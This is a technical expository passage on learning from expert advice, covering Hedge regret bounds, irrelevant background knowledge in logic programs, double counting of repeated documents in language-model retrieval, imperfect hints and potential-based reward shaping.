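The harm from useless advice is easier to limit when the advice comes from experts, because the learner can score each one directly. Weighted Majority, the algorithm from the rain example, can make 2.41 times as many mistakes as the best expert. Hedge removes that factor by dividing its reliance among the experts in proportion to their weights. In *Efficient online algorithms for fast-rate regret bounds under sparsity*, Gaillard and Wintenberger (2018) trace Hedge to Littlestone and Warmuth and to Vovk in the early 1990s.

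Each of N experts starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the learner follows one expert at random, with probability equal to that expert's share of the total weight. It then sees every expert's loss ℓ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies that expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ). The learning rate η controls how quickly experts lose influence. If the user sets η to √(8 ln N/T) for T rounds, the expected regret is at most

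√((T/2) ln N).

As with Winnow, the proof tracks the total weight. Its logarithm starts at ln N, which is the only place the number of experts enters the proof. In each round the logarithm falls by at least η times the learner's expected loss, minus η²/8. At the end, the total weight is at least the best expert's own weight, which is e raised to −η times that expert's total loss. Together, these bounds give a regret of at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, which the chosen η minimizes.

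For 10,000 rounds and 10 experts, the bound is √(5,000 × 2.303), or about 107. With 10,000 experts, it is about 215. Multiplying the number of experts by a thousand only doubles the bound, from 0.011 to 0.021 per round, even if all the added experts are useless.

The bound can't be much lower, because some useless experts will be lucky. Suppose 10,000 people each predict the same 10,000 coin tosses by tossing coins of their own. Any learner will make 5,000 errors on average, but the luckiest of the 10,000 people will typically make only about 4,807. The learner's regret is about 193, even though the advice has made it no worse than the baseline learner.

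A user who mainly wants to avoid harm can give the learner's own forecast a larger starting weight. For an expert that starts with a share p of the weight, the same proof gives a regret of at most ln(1/p)/η + ηT/8. If the learner's own forecast starts with half the weight and η is about 0.024, the outside experts can add at most 59 to the learner's loss over 10,000 rounds, however many there are. The regret bound against the best of 10,000 outside experts rises from 215 to 450, but this seems worthwhile when the user suspects that most of the advice is worthless.

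Gaillard and Wintenberger note that for certain curved losses, Hedge's average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. Squared error is one of them. If forecasts lie between 0 and 1 and the learner predicts their weighted average, then with η = 1/2 the total regret is at most 2 ln N over any number of rounds. That is under 5 for 10 experts and about 18 for 10,000. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, prove bounds that don't grow in rounds where every expert has the same loss.

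### The cost of computation

Useless inputs cause Winnow and Hedge few extra mistakes, but the algorithms still have to process them, and the time each prediction takes is proportional to the number of weights. This is manageable with 10,000 experts, but it becomes a problem when a user wants the learner to consider combinations of signs, such as "a falling barometer and no west wind". Each sign can be required, forbidden or ignored, so n signs give 3ⁿ combinations, and 20 signs give about 3.5 billion. If two of those combinations are relevant, Winnow makes at most about 129 mistakes, but it needs a weight for each of the 3.5 billion.

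Khardon and colleagues show that the Perceptron can work with all the combinations without storing their weights, by counting the signs on which pairs of examples agree. But with this shortcut, the number of mistakes can grow exponentially with n. They also prove that Winnow, which makes fewer mistakes, has no comparable shortcut in general unless computers can quickly solve a class of counting problems that most computer scientists believe to be intractable.

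One compromise is to limit the size of the combinations. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes Expanded-Winnow, whose mistakes grow with d log n when there are n attributes and each combination involves at most d of them. The algorithm needs nᵈ steps per example, which is a billion for 1,000 attributes in combinations of three.

### Irrelevant background knowledge in logic programs

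The gap between learning and searching is especially large in inductive logic programming. The learner searches for rules that, together with the user's background knowledge, cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Given facts about parents and some examples of grandparents, it can find the rule that A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of some C who is a parent of B. Names for properties and relations in the background knowledge, such as "parent", are called predicates. If the user also supplies "neighbour" and "employer", the learner must consider rules that use those too.

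*Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs* (Cropper, 2019) gives an upper bound on the number of programs that a learner can build from rule templates. With p predicates, m templates of at most j conditions each, and programs of c rules, the bound is (m × p^(j+1))^c. For four templates, two conditions and two rules, doubling the predicates from 10 to 20 raises the bound from 16 million programs to about a billion, a factor of 64. For six rules, the factor is 262,144. In the two-rule case, the number of examples sufficient for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence rises only from 196 to 238, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of programs.

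Cropper tested this in practice with a learner that adds every program it learns to its background knowledge, so that later tasks can reuse it. In one experiment, each task was to write a program, from a single example, that moves a robot and a ball around a six-by-six grid. In the other, each task was to build a Lego structure on a row of six positions. The learner had 60 seconds per task at each program length, and Cropper gave it up to 20,000 tasks, with five repetitions.

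On the Lego tasks, the learner that remembered everything got worse after 12,000 tasks, and by 20,000 it could solve only about 80%. A version that forgot duplicate programs solved all of them and was three times as fast. On the robot tasks, remembering everything lowered the share of tasks solved by less than one percentage point, though forgetting duplicates still doubled the speed. Cropper found that the robot learner could almost always reuse an earlier program, so it rarely needed more than two new rules. Since the number of rules is the exponent in the formula, the benefit of knowledge that shortens the program can easily outweigh the effect of the extra predicates.

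This also makes it hard to decide what to forget. Cropper tried a second method that estimated whether each predicate was worth the extra searching it caused, but it did no better than remembering everything because it rarely forgot anything. With 1,000 predicates and programs of three rules, one more useless predicate enlarges the search space by only 0.9%, so each looks harmless when judged alone, but another thousand make the space 512 times as large. Finding the smallest sufficient set of knowledge is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

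The experiments are better evidence about redundant knowledge than about useless knowledge, because the successful method removed only duplicates. Cropper also counted a task as solved when the learner found a program that fit the example and did not test whether those programs worked on new cases.

Later work removes bad rules from the search but keeps the predicates. Cropper and Cerna (2025), in *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules*, call a rule pointless if it has a redundant condition or can't help to exclude negative examples. Requiring someone to be both a mother and a woman, for example, is redundant. Skipping such rules cut learning times by as much as 99% without reducing accuracy. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) describes a program that uses the background knowledge to find pointless rules before learning starts. In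 one case, ten seconds of preprocessing cut the learning time from over ten hours to two seconds. The paper includes a proof that no best program contains any of the removed rules, whereas removing a whole predicate may ,exclude the best program.

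## Counting repeated information once

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 65% of the time, and a learner starts with even odds on a new question. If the source says yes, the learner should use Bayes' rule to multiply the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, which makes the probability of yes 0.65. Three independent yes reports of the same quality would multiply the odds by that factor three times and give 0.865. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability should stay at 0.65. A learner that treats the copies as independent makes a mistake statisticians call double counting, and arrives at 0.865 anyway. With ten reports in all, nine of them copies, it would reach 0.998.

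Double counting can leave a learner worse off than if it had received no report. When the source says yes, the answer is yes 65% of the time. A learner that counts the report once forecasts 0.65 and has an expected squared error of 0.2275, compared with 0.25 for a learner that ignores the report and stays at 0.5. A learner that counts three copies as separate evidence forecasts 0.865, which raises its expected error to 0.274, even though every copy is as accurate as the original.

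### Reports that share some of their errors

Most repeated information is only partly redundant. Several weather forecasters may read the same satellite images and add their own judgement, so their errors are correlated but not identical. The correlation ρ between the errors in two such reports measures their dependence, and is 0 for independent reports and 1 for exact copies.

For numerical estimates, a short formula gives the worth of correlated reports. If each report has an error variance of σ², the average of n independent reports has a variance of σ²/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the average of k reports has a variance of σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. Setting the two equal gives

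n = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits this result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler, and notes that it assumes normally distributed errors with the same variance. Five forecasters with a dependence of 0.5 are worth about 1.67 independent ones. Twenty are worth about 1.9, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. One extra forecaster with separate data would add more information than a thousand extra forecasters who read the same images.

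Yes-or-no reports need a slightly different calculation. For example, if a news agency is right 75% of the time and three newspapers each have a 20% chance of reversing its report, each newspaper is right about 65% of the time, and the dependence between any two is about 0.3. If all three say yes, the agency almost certainly said yes. But the agency may be wrong, so the probability of yes cannot exceed 75%, however many newspapers agree. The table uses Shao and colleagues' exact weights for three agreeing reports, each 65% reliable.

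| Dependence | Worth in independent reports, by the formula | Exact worth for yes-or-no reports | Probability of yes, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.650 |

### Experts who go by several names

A learner that finds out the right answer after each round can work out which experts are good, but repetition affects how long this takes. Hedge relies on each expert in proportion to its weight, and it normally gives every name the same starting weight. If a bad forecaster is listed under 999 names and a good one under a single name, the bad one starts with 99.9% of the weight. With the usual learning rate for 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bad forecaster must lose 93 points more than the good one before Hedge relies on them equally.

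Chernov and Vovk (2010), in *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, look for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of experts listed. They compare the learner's loss with a loss that at least a fraction ε of the experts matched or beat, rather than with the loss of the single best expert. The learner's loss minus this comparison loss is its quantile regret, and 1/ε is the effective number of experts. If half the listed experts are copies of the best forecaster, the effective number is 2, however many are listed.

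They prove that a learner can keep its quantile regret after T rounds to at most

2√(T ln(1/ε)) + 7√T.

The bound holds for every T and every ε at once, so the user doesn't have to know either in advance. The list of experts can be infinite. The best learning rate depends on ε, which isn't known in advance, so the algorithm in effect runs many learning rates in parallel. It keeps a weighted total of terms that grow exponentially as the learner falls behind each expert, and chooses every prediction so that the total stays at or below 1. If the learner fell too far behind a fraction ε of the experts, their terms alone would push the total above 1.

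The constants in Chernov and Vovk's bound are large. For 10,000 rounds and ε = 1/2, the bound is about 867, and 700 of that comes from the second term, which doesn't depend on the experts. Hedge has a much lower bound if the user knows the number of rounds. Even with a learning rate meant for 10,000 distinct experts, its regret against the better half of them is at most about 115, by the same proof as for an expert with a large starting weight. Chernov and Vovk's result is therefore more useful as proof that the number of names needn't matter than as a forecast of the learner's regret. The first explicit bound of this kind, which other researchers proved for NormalHedge in 2009, has a term that grows with the number of names. With ten experts, Chernov and Vovk's bound is lower than NormalHedge's for about the first 28 million rounds.

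The name "effective number" is also misleading, because the number depends on the share of experts who do well, not on how many are distinct. It is small when good advice is repeated. But when the bad forecaster has 999 names, only one name in a thousand does well, so the effective number is 1,000 even though the list contains just two opinions.

The user can count each source once by giving every source the same starting weight and dividing that weight among the source's names. Chernov and Vovk also prove their bound for unequal starting weights, with ε as the total weight of the experts who did well enough. Here the good forecaster starts with half the weight.

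| Starting weights | Weight of the good forecaster | Chernov and Vovk's bound, 10,000 rounds | Hedge's bound, tuned for that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every name | 1/1,000 | 1,226 | 186 |
| Equal for every source | 1/2 | 867 | 59 |

With Hedge, weighting by source removes the effect of exact copies. Identical experts have identical losses, so their weights shrink together and always add up to the weight one expert would have. In the earlier weather example, the bulletin and the two clerks who copy it would share one vote, and rain would again win by two to one. If one clerk also looks at the sky and is more accurate than the bulletin, his share of the group's weight grows.

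Grouping experts wrongly does little harm in this setting. Suppose a user with ten independent experts files nine of them under one source by mistake. Each of the nine starts with 1/18 of the weight instead of 1/10, and Hedge's regret bound over 10,000 rounds rises from 107 to 120. Hedge then corrects the weights as feedback arrives. Grouping experts therefore makes sense whenever they seem likely to share a source, though it won't stop an attacker who can pass off false identities as separate sources.

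### Repeated documents in a language model's prompt

A language model that answers from documents usually has no such feedback. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents that seem relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. The model has to weigh them in one go, with no record of which sources have been right before.

Copies are common in such material. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) sampled 200,000 English news articles published between 2017 and 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is higher, because the sample held only 28% of the collection and so missed many matching articles. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. Facts also recur within a document. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that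 19.5% of the questions in a benchmark on long documents relied on a fact that the document also stated outside the marked place.

Paraphrases of one document can change a model's answer more often than documents by different authors. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web passages arguing for either answer. For 200 of the questions, he recorded each model's answer without documents, then added up to ten passages that opposed it and counted how often the model changed its answer. The passages were either different documents or rewordings of a single one.

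| Model | Changed its answer, different documents | Changed its answer, rewordings of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With one or two passages, different documents changed Llama's answer more often than rewordings of the same document did, but with more passages the rewordings changed it more often. A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the questions have no agreed answer. But ten authors should count for more than one author repeated ten times, so it is hard to defend changing the answer more often for rewordings.

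The effect weakened when the prompt already contained one passage supporting each side. Llama then responded more to different documents than to rewordings, although smaller models sometimes still responded more to rewordings. Asking the models to reason step by step about the evidence barely changed their probabilities. Asking a model what influenced it also can't replace a test. When Naphade asked Llama which passage would matter most if removed, it named the right one for only 26% of questions.

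Repetition has much less effect when nothing in the prompt or the model's memory contradicts the repeated fact. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,900 questions about fictional events, so that the models couldn't know the answers from training. Every document supported the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five identical copies and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five documents of different genres, such as a news report and a blog post, it answered 87.8% correctly. The other three models showed much the same pattern.

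Ross and colleagues repeated the test on 252 questions for which no document contained the exact wording of the answer or anything close to it. Five different documents still raised accuracy from 41.7% to 64.7%, so the benefit did not come only from one document happening to state the answer word for word. This is probably because a model that misses a fact in one document may find it in another that describes it differently, whereas a copy gives it the same text again.

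Copies therefore seem to matter most as a tie-breaker between rival claims. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this directly on 13 models with downloadable weights. They took descriptions of fictional people, buildings and other things, changed one detail in each to make a conflicting version, and attributed the two versions to different kinds of source. Without repetition, most models gave more probability to details from government agencies and newspapers than to those from private individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side an advantage in three different ways:

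- Two different users each posted the same table of facts. All 13 models now favoured the social media version, and the average shift in probability was 34 points.
- The same two users appeared together above a single table. The models kept to the government's version, with an average shift of only 6 points.
- One user's table appeared twice. All the models favoured the repeated version again, and the average shift was 30 points.

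The repeated table had five times the effect of the second user, even though only the second user added new evidence. The models were responding mainly to how often the text appeared.

Telling the models to assess the sources and not let "simple repetition" influence their choice reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without one, and added an instruction to consider credibility. When a government source's claim conflicted with an unattributed claim that appeared twice, repetition shifted preferences by 9.6 points, down from 45.9. The preference for the government source without repetition also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

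### How the text is divided

Cutting one document into several pieces can make information appear repeated even when no words are copied. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) took four 40-word passages from one document that supported a particular answer and put them in the prompt as either one record or four, with the same words in the same order. Across four small models and two sets of questions, splitting the record raised the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

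Some of this came from the extra headers and labels that four records need. A stricter comparison gave both prompts six slots and the same length, and changed only the number of slots that held the text. All sixteen effects kept their direction but shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, and four were too small to distinguish from zero.

A second set of prompts, about fictional products, gave less consistent results. The four records were different kinds of text restating one marketing brief. Splitting them into separate records raised the probability of the promoted answer by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. With four independent sources, merging reduced their influence in three models and increased it in Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B result is an average, and the effect depended heavily on the order of the records. Merging lowered the independent sources'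 influence by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 points in the reverse order. Tests for double counting should therefore use several orders and report the results for each separately.

Liu and colleagues recommend grouping records by source, removing exact copies, and giving the model one record per source that keeps any material found in only some of the copies. The extra material is worth keeping because a record with all four passages raised the probability of the supported answer by 3 to 30 points more than a record with only one.

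### Telling a model about copies, or removing them

All this assumes that somebody knows which documents share a source. When somebody does, the simplest remedy is to tell the model. Metales and colleagues tried this with 80 false claims about invented people, which the models could not check. They showed each model one news report of a claim, three identical reports from different outlets, or the same three reports with a note that they were all reprints of one agency story. The table gives the share of claims that each model accepted as true.

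| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

If the models had counted the source once, the last column would match the first. The two smaller models still treated the reprints as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, rejecting every claim although it had accepted 64% of them after one report. It also rejected every true claim that came with the note, so it seems to have taken the note as a warning about the story. A test that used only ten copies would have missed much of the effect, because Llama accepted only 44% of the claims after ten copies and phi4 only 50%.

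The alternative is to remove the copies. Metales and colleagues linked articles into chains whenever two of them shared enough of their five-word sequences. This method caught 92% of reprints that had lost their agency credit, first line and last third. It caught none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced from 200 articles.

A detector that finds 92% of copies still isn't good enough for a rule that counts sources. If a learner believes any claim that appears to come from two separate sources, every copy the detector misses looks like a second source. For a false story with ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. In a simulated stream of news, this rule accepted 57% of copied lies but only 50% of true claims, since half of the true claims came from a single source. Simply requiring three reports was worse, because it accepted all of the copied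 lies and only a quarter of the true claims.

Showing a model one report from each chain and letting it judge the claim worked better. In the same simulation, the share of copied lies that four models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of truths they accepted fell by at most 4. The method helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, because that model usually accepted the first report anyway.

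Independent reporting tends to introduce new names, figures and quotations, and Metales and colleagues used this to catch rewrites. Their second detector flags a report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these items are missing from an earlier report on the same subject. It caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. The researchers then ran both detectors on about 15,000 real articles into which they had inserted claims. With the detectors on, phi4 accepted 14% of the rewritten lies, compared with about 60% when it was given every report. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama.

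However, the second detector found only 17% of the articles that human journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own material. Liu and colleagues prove that no detector that reads only the text can always be right, because two reporters could in principle write the same words independently. Publishers' records of where a story came from are therefore worth keeping.

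### When counting once makes answers worse

When articles contain some new material, counting each source once throws that material away. The loss can't be measured on ordinary news, because there is no way to know how much the evidence is really worth. Shao and colleagues therefore generated 2,976 small puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer whose exact probability a program can calculate. Each puzzle has two sources with three reports each, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. The dependence between reports from the same source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt gives the model these figures, the starting probability of yes, and the source of each report.

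The models answered each puzzle with and without an instruction that said, for each source, to "use only its earliest original report and count it once". Suppose that all six reports say yes and that the starting odds are even. A model following the instruction should combine two reports and answer 0.775, which is right if the dependence is 1. If the dependence is 0.3, the right answer is 0.892. If it is 0, the reports share a label but not their errors, like three instruments at one weather station with separate faults. All six are then independent evidence, and the right answer is 0.976.

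We can calculate the error of such a rule before giving any model a puzzle. The table gives each rule's average squared distance from the exact probability.

| Dependence | Count every report | Use each source's earliest report | Use the majority of each source's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

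Counting every report is better than keeping only the earliest when dependence is 0.3, and worse when it is 0.6. The majority rule also counts each source once, but it wastes less information because it uses all three reports to decide what the source said. Of these rules, the majority is a good choice when the dependence is unknown.

Shao and colleagues measure the instruction's value by its "paired gain", the average of (q − b)² − (q′ − b)², where b is the exact probability, q is the model's ordinary answer and q′ is its answer under the instruction. A positive gain means the instruction reduced the model's average squared error. They also count how often a model obeyed, meaning its answer was within 0.001 of what the rule gives.

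| Model | Obeyed the rule, dependence 0 (of 744 puzzles) | Paired gain, dependence 0 | Paired gain, dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | −0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | −0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | +0.014 | +0.003 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their forecasts got worse. Without it, they had already given the exact probability in all but one of their 1,488 answers at dependence 0, so following it could only make them less accurate. The instruction increased their squared error by 0.044, about a third of the squared error that even a perfect forecaster would have on these puzzles. The increase shrinks as dependence rises and disappears at 1, where the later reports really do add no information.

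Haiku gave too much weight to sources whose reports all agreed, and this did more harm the more dependent the reports were. The instruction therefore made Haiku's answers worse at low dependence and better at high dependence, although Haiku obeyed it about equally often in both cases. Luna tended to stay too close to the starting probability. It hardly ever followed the rule when doing so would have changed its answer, but the instruction still moved its answers somewhat nearer the truth at dependence 0. At dependence 1, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

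A different note stated that copies and rewordings add nothing, but that other reports from the same source may add something, depending on how they came about. This note did almost no harm, with a largest loss of 0.0002 across the four models. But when dependence was 1, it improved Haiku's result by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict rule. The best instruction depends on the mistakes a model already makes.

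These puzzles are easier than real evidence in one important way, because the prompt states how reliable and how dependent the reports are. Shao and colleagues also ran 998 of them with the dependence described only in words and without the error rates for the sources and their reports. Opus and Sol had both matched the exact probability in all 998 puzzles with the full figures, but without them Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. The strongest models can evidently do the arithmetic for dependent reports, but they still need to be given the figures.

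A user can estimate the paired gain on real questions without knowing the exact probabilities, if the correct answers eventually become known. If Y is 1 when the answer turns out to be yes and 0 when it is no, the expected value of (q − Y)² is b(1 − b) + (q − b)². The first term is the same with and without the instruction, so it cancels when the user subtracts the squared error with the instruction from the squared error without it. If a model says 0.9 without the instruction and 0.7 with it, and the answer is yes, that question contributes 0.01 − 0.09, or −0.08. Results from single questions are very noisy, so the user needs enough questions to tell whether the average gain is above zero.

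The user should repeat the test after any change to the prompt. When Shao and colleagues later reran 998 puzzles with an added sentence telling the models not to show their reasoning, the number Haiku answered exactly right fell from 375 to 75.

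## Recovering from mistaken advice

A learner usually has to act on advice before it can find out whether the advice is right. Wrong advice will therefore cause some loss, and a designer can only limit that loss and make sure it eventually stops. How well the designer can do this depends largely on whether the advice enters as a prior, a hint, a bonus or an extra feature.

### The price of a wrong prior

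Suppose a user is almost sure that a coin is fair, but it actually lands heads 90% of the time. The learner considers both hypotheses and, before each toss, averages their forecasts, weighted by how probable each hypothesis now seems. Its log loss on a toss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the result, so the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

Let π be the prior weight that the user gave to the true hypothesis. The learner's probability for the whole sequence of tosses is a weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities. The true hypothesis alone contributes π times its probability, so the average is at least that large. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total log loss is at most ln(1/π) more than that of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start. The bound holds for any number of hypotheses and tosses.

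The table also shows the average number of tosses needed for the evidence to cancel the prior, for this coin and for one that lands heads 60% of the time.

| Prior weight on the truth | Limit on extra log loss | Tosses to reach even odds, 90% coin | Tosses to reach even odds, 60% coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 19 | 343 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 38 | 686 |
| 0 | None | Never | Never |

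Recovery takes longer with the 60% coin because its tosses look much like those of a fair one. The limit on log loss is the same, since being wrong about such a coin adds little loss per toss. But a learner that acts on whichever hypothesis is more probable could act on the wrong one for hundreds of rounds. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly warns that when a learner starts with prior beliefs about rewards, updating on evidence doesn't ensure that a wrong prior fades quickly enough for a particular problem.

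The last row of the table leads to the practical rule that no user's claim should get a probability of zero or one. Probability one is as dangerous as probability zero, because it leaves nothing for the alternatives. Following the rule adds very little log loss when the claim is true. With a probability of 0.99 instead of 1, the extra loss is at most ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, however long the learner runs.

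A designer can enforce this rule by mixing the user's prior with the default prior that the baseline learner uses. If the default gets 1% of the weight, the learner's log loss cannot exceed the baseline's by more than ln(100), or 4.6, whatever the user believes. With an equal mixture, the limit is 0.7, but when the user's prior is the better one, the learner's loss may also be up to 0.7 higher than if it had used that prior alone. The default must give some weight to every possibility the designer wants the learner to be able to discover.

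### Hints that are sometimes wrong

A user supplies a prior once, but many sources give a new hint in every round, and some of those hints will be wrong. Suppose a boat can move up to one kilometre each hour in any direction. Moving into the wind uses extra fuel, and moving with it saves fuel. Before each move, the crew gets a forecast of the wind's direction, but they learn the actual direction only afterward.

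Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning with Imperfect Hints*, study this kind of problem. The learner picks a point x at most a distance of 1 from the origin, then sees a cost vector c of length at most 1. Its loss is the dot product ⟨c, x⟩. The hint is another vector, h, also of length at most 1, and it is good if

⟨c, h⟩ ≥ α‖c‖²

for a chosen threshold α above zero. If both vectors have length 1, then α = 0.5 accepts any forecast within 60 degrees of the true direction. A forecast at right angles to the wind counts as bad, although it is merely useless.

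Regret here is the boat's loss minus that of the best single move, repeated every hour. Without hints, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee over T rounds is of order √T. With B bad hints, Bhaskara and colleagues' result gives a regret of at most a constant times

√B + √(1 + B) × ln(1 + T − B)/α.

If B is 0, the bound is ln(1 + T)/α, which is far below √T when T is large. If B equals T, the logarithm is zero and the bound is √T, the same order as without hints. The learner doesn't need to know B or α, so the bound holds for every α at once. It never exceeds order √T, because every hint counts as bad when α is high enough.

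Without its constant, the bound for 10,000 rounds and α = 0.5 is 18 with no bad hints, 27 with one and 64 with ten. It passes 100, which is √T, at about 26 bad hints. The guarantee is therefore clearly better than the one without hints only if nearly all the hints are good. Because of the constant, a learner that gets only bad hints could still do a few times worse than one that gets no hints.

The algorithm works as follows:

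1. An ordinary learner proposes a point, p, without looking at the current hint.
2. The algorithm moves the proposal away from the predicted cost, to p − h(1 − ‖p‖²)/(2r). The number r starts at 1 and measures distrust.
3. If the hint turns out to have pointed away from the cost, so that ⟨c, h⟩ is negative, r² rises by the size of ⟨c, h⟩.
4. The ordinary learner receives the cost, adjusted for the effect of the hint, and updates.

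If the proposal is to stay put, the first forecast moves the boat by 500 metres. After 99 forecasts that were exactly opposite to the truth, r is 10, and the next forecast moves the boat by 50 metres. However, r never falls, so a forecaster who improves does not regain the lost influence.

Good hints help so much because how far the learner moves in response to a hint depends on its initial proposal. A proposal near the edge of the allowed region leaves less room to move than one in the middle. This dependence adds a curved term to the loss, and learners can achieve much lower regret on curved losses, as Hedge does with squared error.

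No algorithm can avoid a regret of order √B. Suppose that for the first B hours the wind comes from the east or west at random, while every forecast says north. No crew can save fuel on average, but in hindsight one direction will have been better by about √B. If the wind then always comes from the more common side and every forecast is perfect, the boat can match the best fixed course from then on but can't make up the early difference. Bhaskara and colleagues show that spreading the bad hints randomly over the whole run does not remove this regret.

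When every hint is good, this protection does not change the order of the bound. An earlier algorithm required every hint to be good, yet its bound was higher by a factor equal to the number of dimensions. The skier had to give up some consistency for robustness because she made one large purchase. The boat makes thousands of small moves and can correct its course after each.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

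In reinforcement learning, advice often comes as a bonus added to the reward. Such advice can be harder to recover from when it is mistaken, because it changes the learner's objective. For example, a robot starts at A, in a corridor that leads through B to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A reward is multiplied by 0.9 for each step after the first, so the direct route, which takes two steps, is worth 0.9, and pacing between A and B forever is worth nothing.

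A designer now adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal. The direct route earns 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8. Pacing back and forth earns the bonus on every other step, which adds up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or 5.26. The best policy is now to pace forever, like the bicycle program that collects points by riding in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known failures of this type to bonuses that are not differences in potential. With discounting, the safe bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the number that the designer gives to state s and γ is the discount, here 0.9. To see why it is safe, add up the bonuses along a route, discounting each by the time at which it arrives:

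[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The last state's term is zero if the designer gives final states a potential of zero. If the task never ends, the last state's term approaches zero as T grows, provided the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the robot starts. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

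In the corridor, the designer could give B a potential of 1, and A and the goal a potential of 0. Moving from A to B now gives a reward of 0.9, and moving back gives −1, which is −0.9 after discounting, so each round trip adds up to zero. The direct route is again worth 0.9.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose a trapdoor next to A ends the episode without a reward, and the designer gives it a potential of 2 because it is close to the goal in a straight line. Stepping into it gives the robot a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. The episode ends before any of this is subtracted, so falling through the trapdoor becomes the best policy.

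Fading out a bonus can cause a similar error. Suppose the designer multiplies the bonus by a weight that drops from 1 to 0.5 while the robot is at B. The robot earns 0.9 on the way out and loses only 0.45 on the way back, so pacing again yields a net gain. Bahrpeyma explains that the weight must apply to the potential itself, with the new weight on the state the robot enters and the old weight on the state it leaves. The robot then earns 0.45 on the way out and loses 0.45 on the way back.

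Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another reason why a learner can recover from a bad potential. Many learners keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Wiewiora proves that adding potential-based bonuses has the same effect on learning as starting the Q-values at the potential, so mistaken advice amounts to a bad first guess. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to the right value, 22 updates remove 90% of the initial error.

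That recovery takes time because the learner has to try the misjudged actions often enough to correct its judgment of them. The theorem concerns only the best policy, not how soon the learner finds it. Bahrpeyma also cites an experiment with neural networks in which adding the same constant to every potential changed the learner's performance, although in theory it should make no difference.

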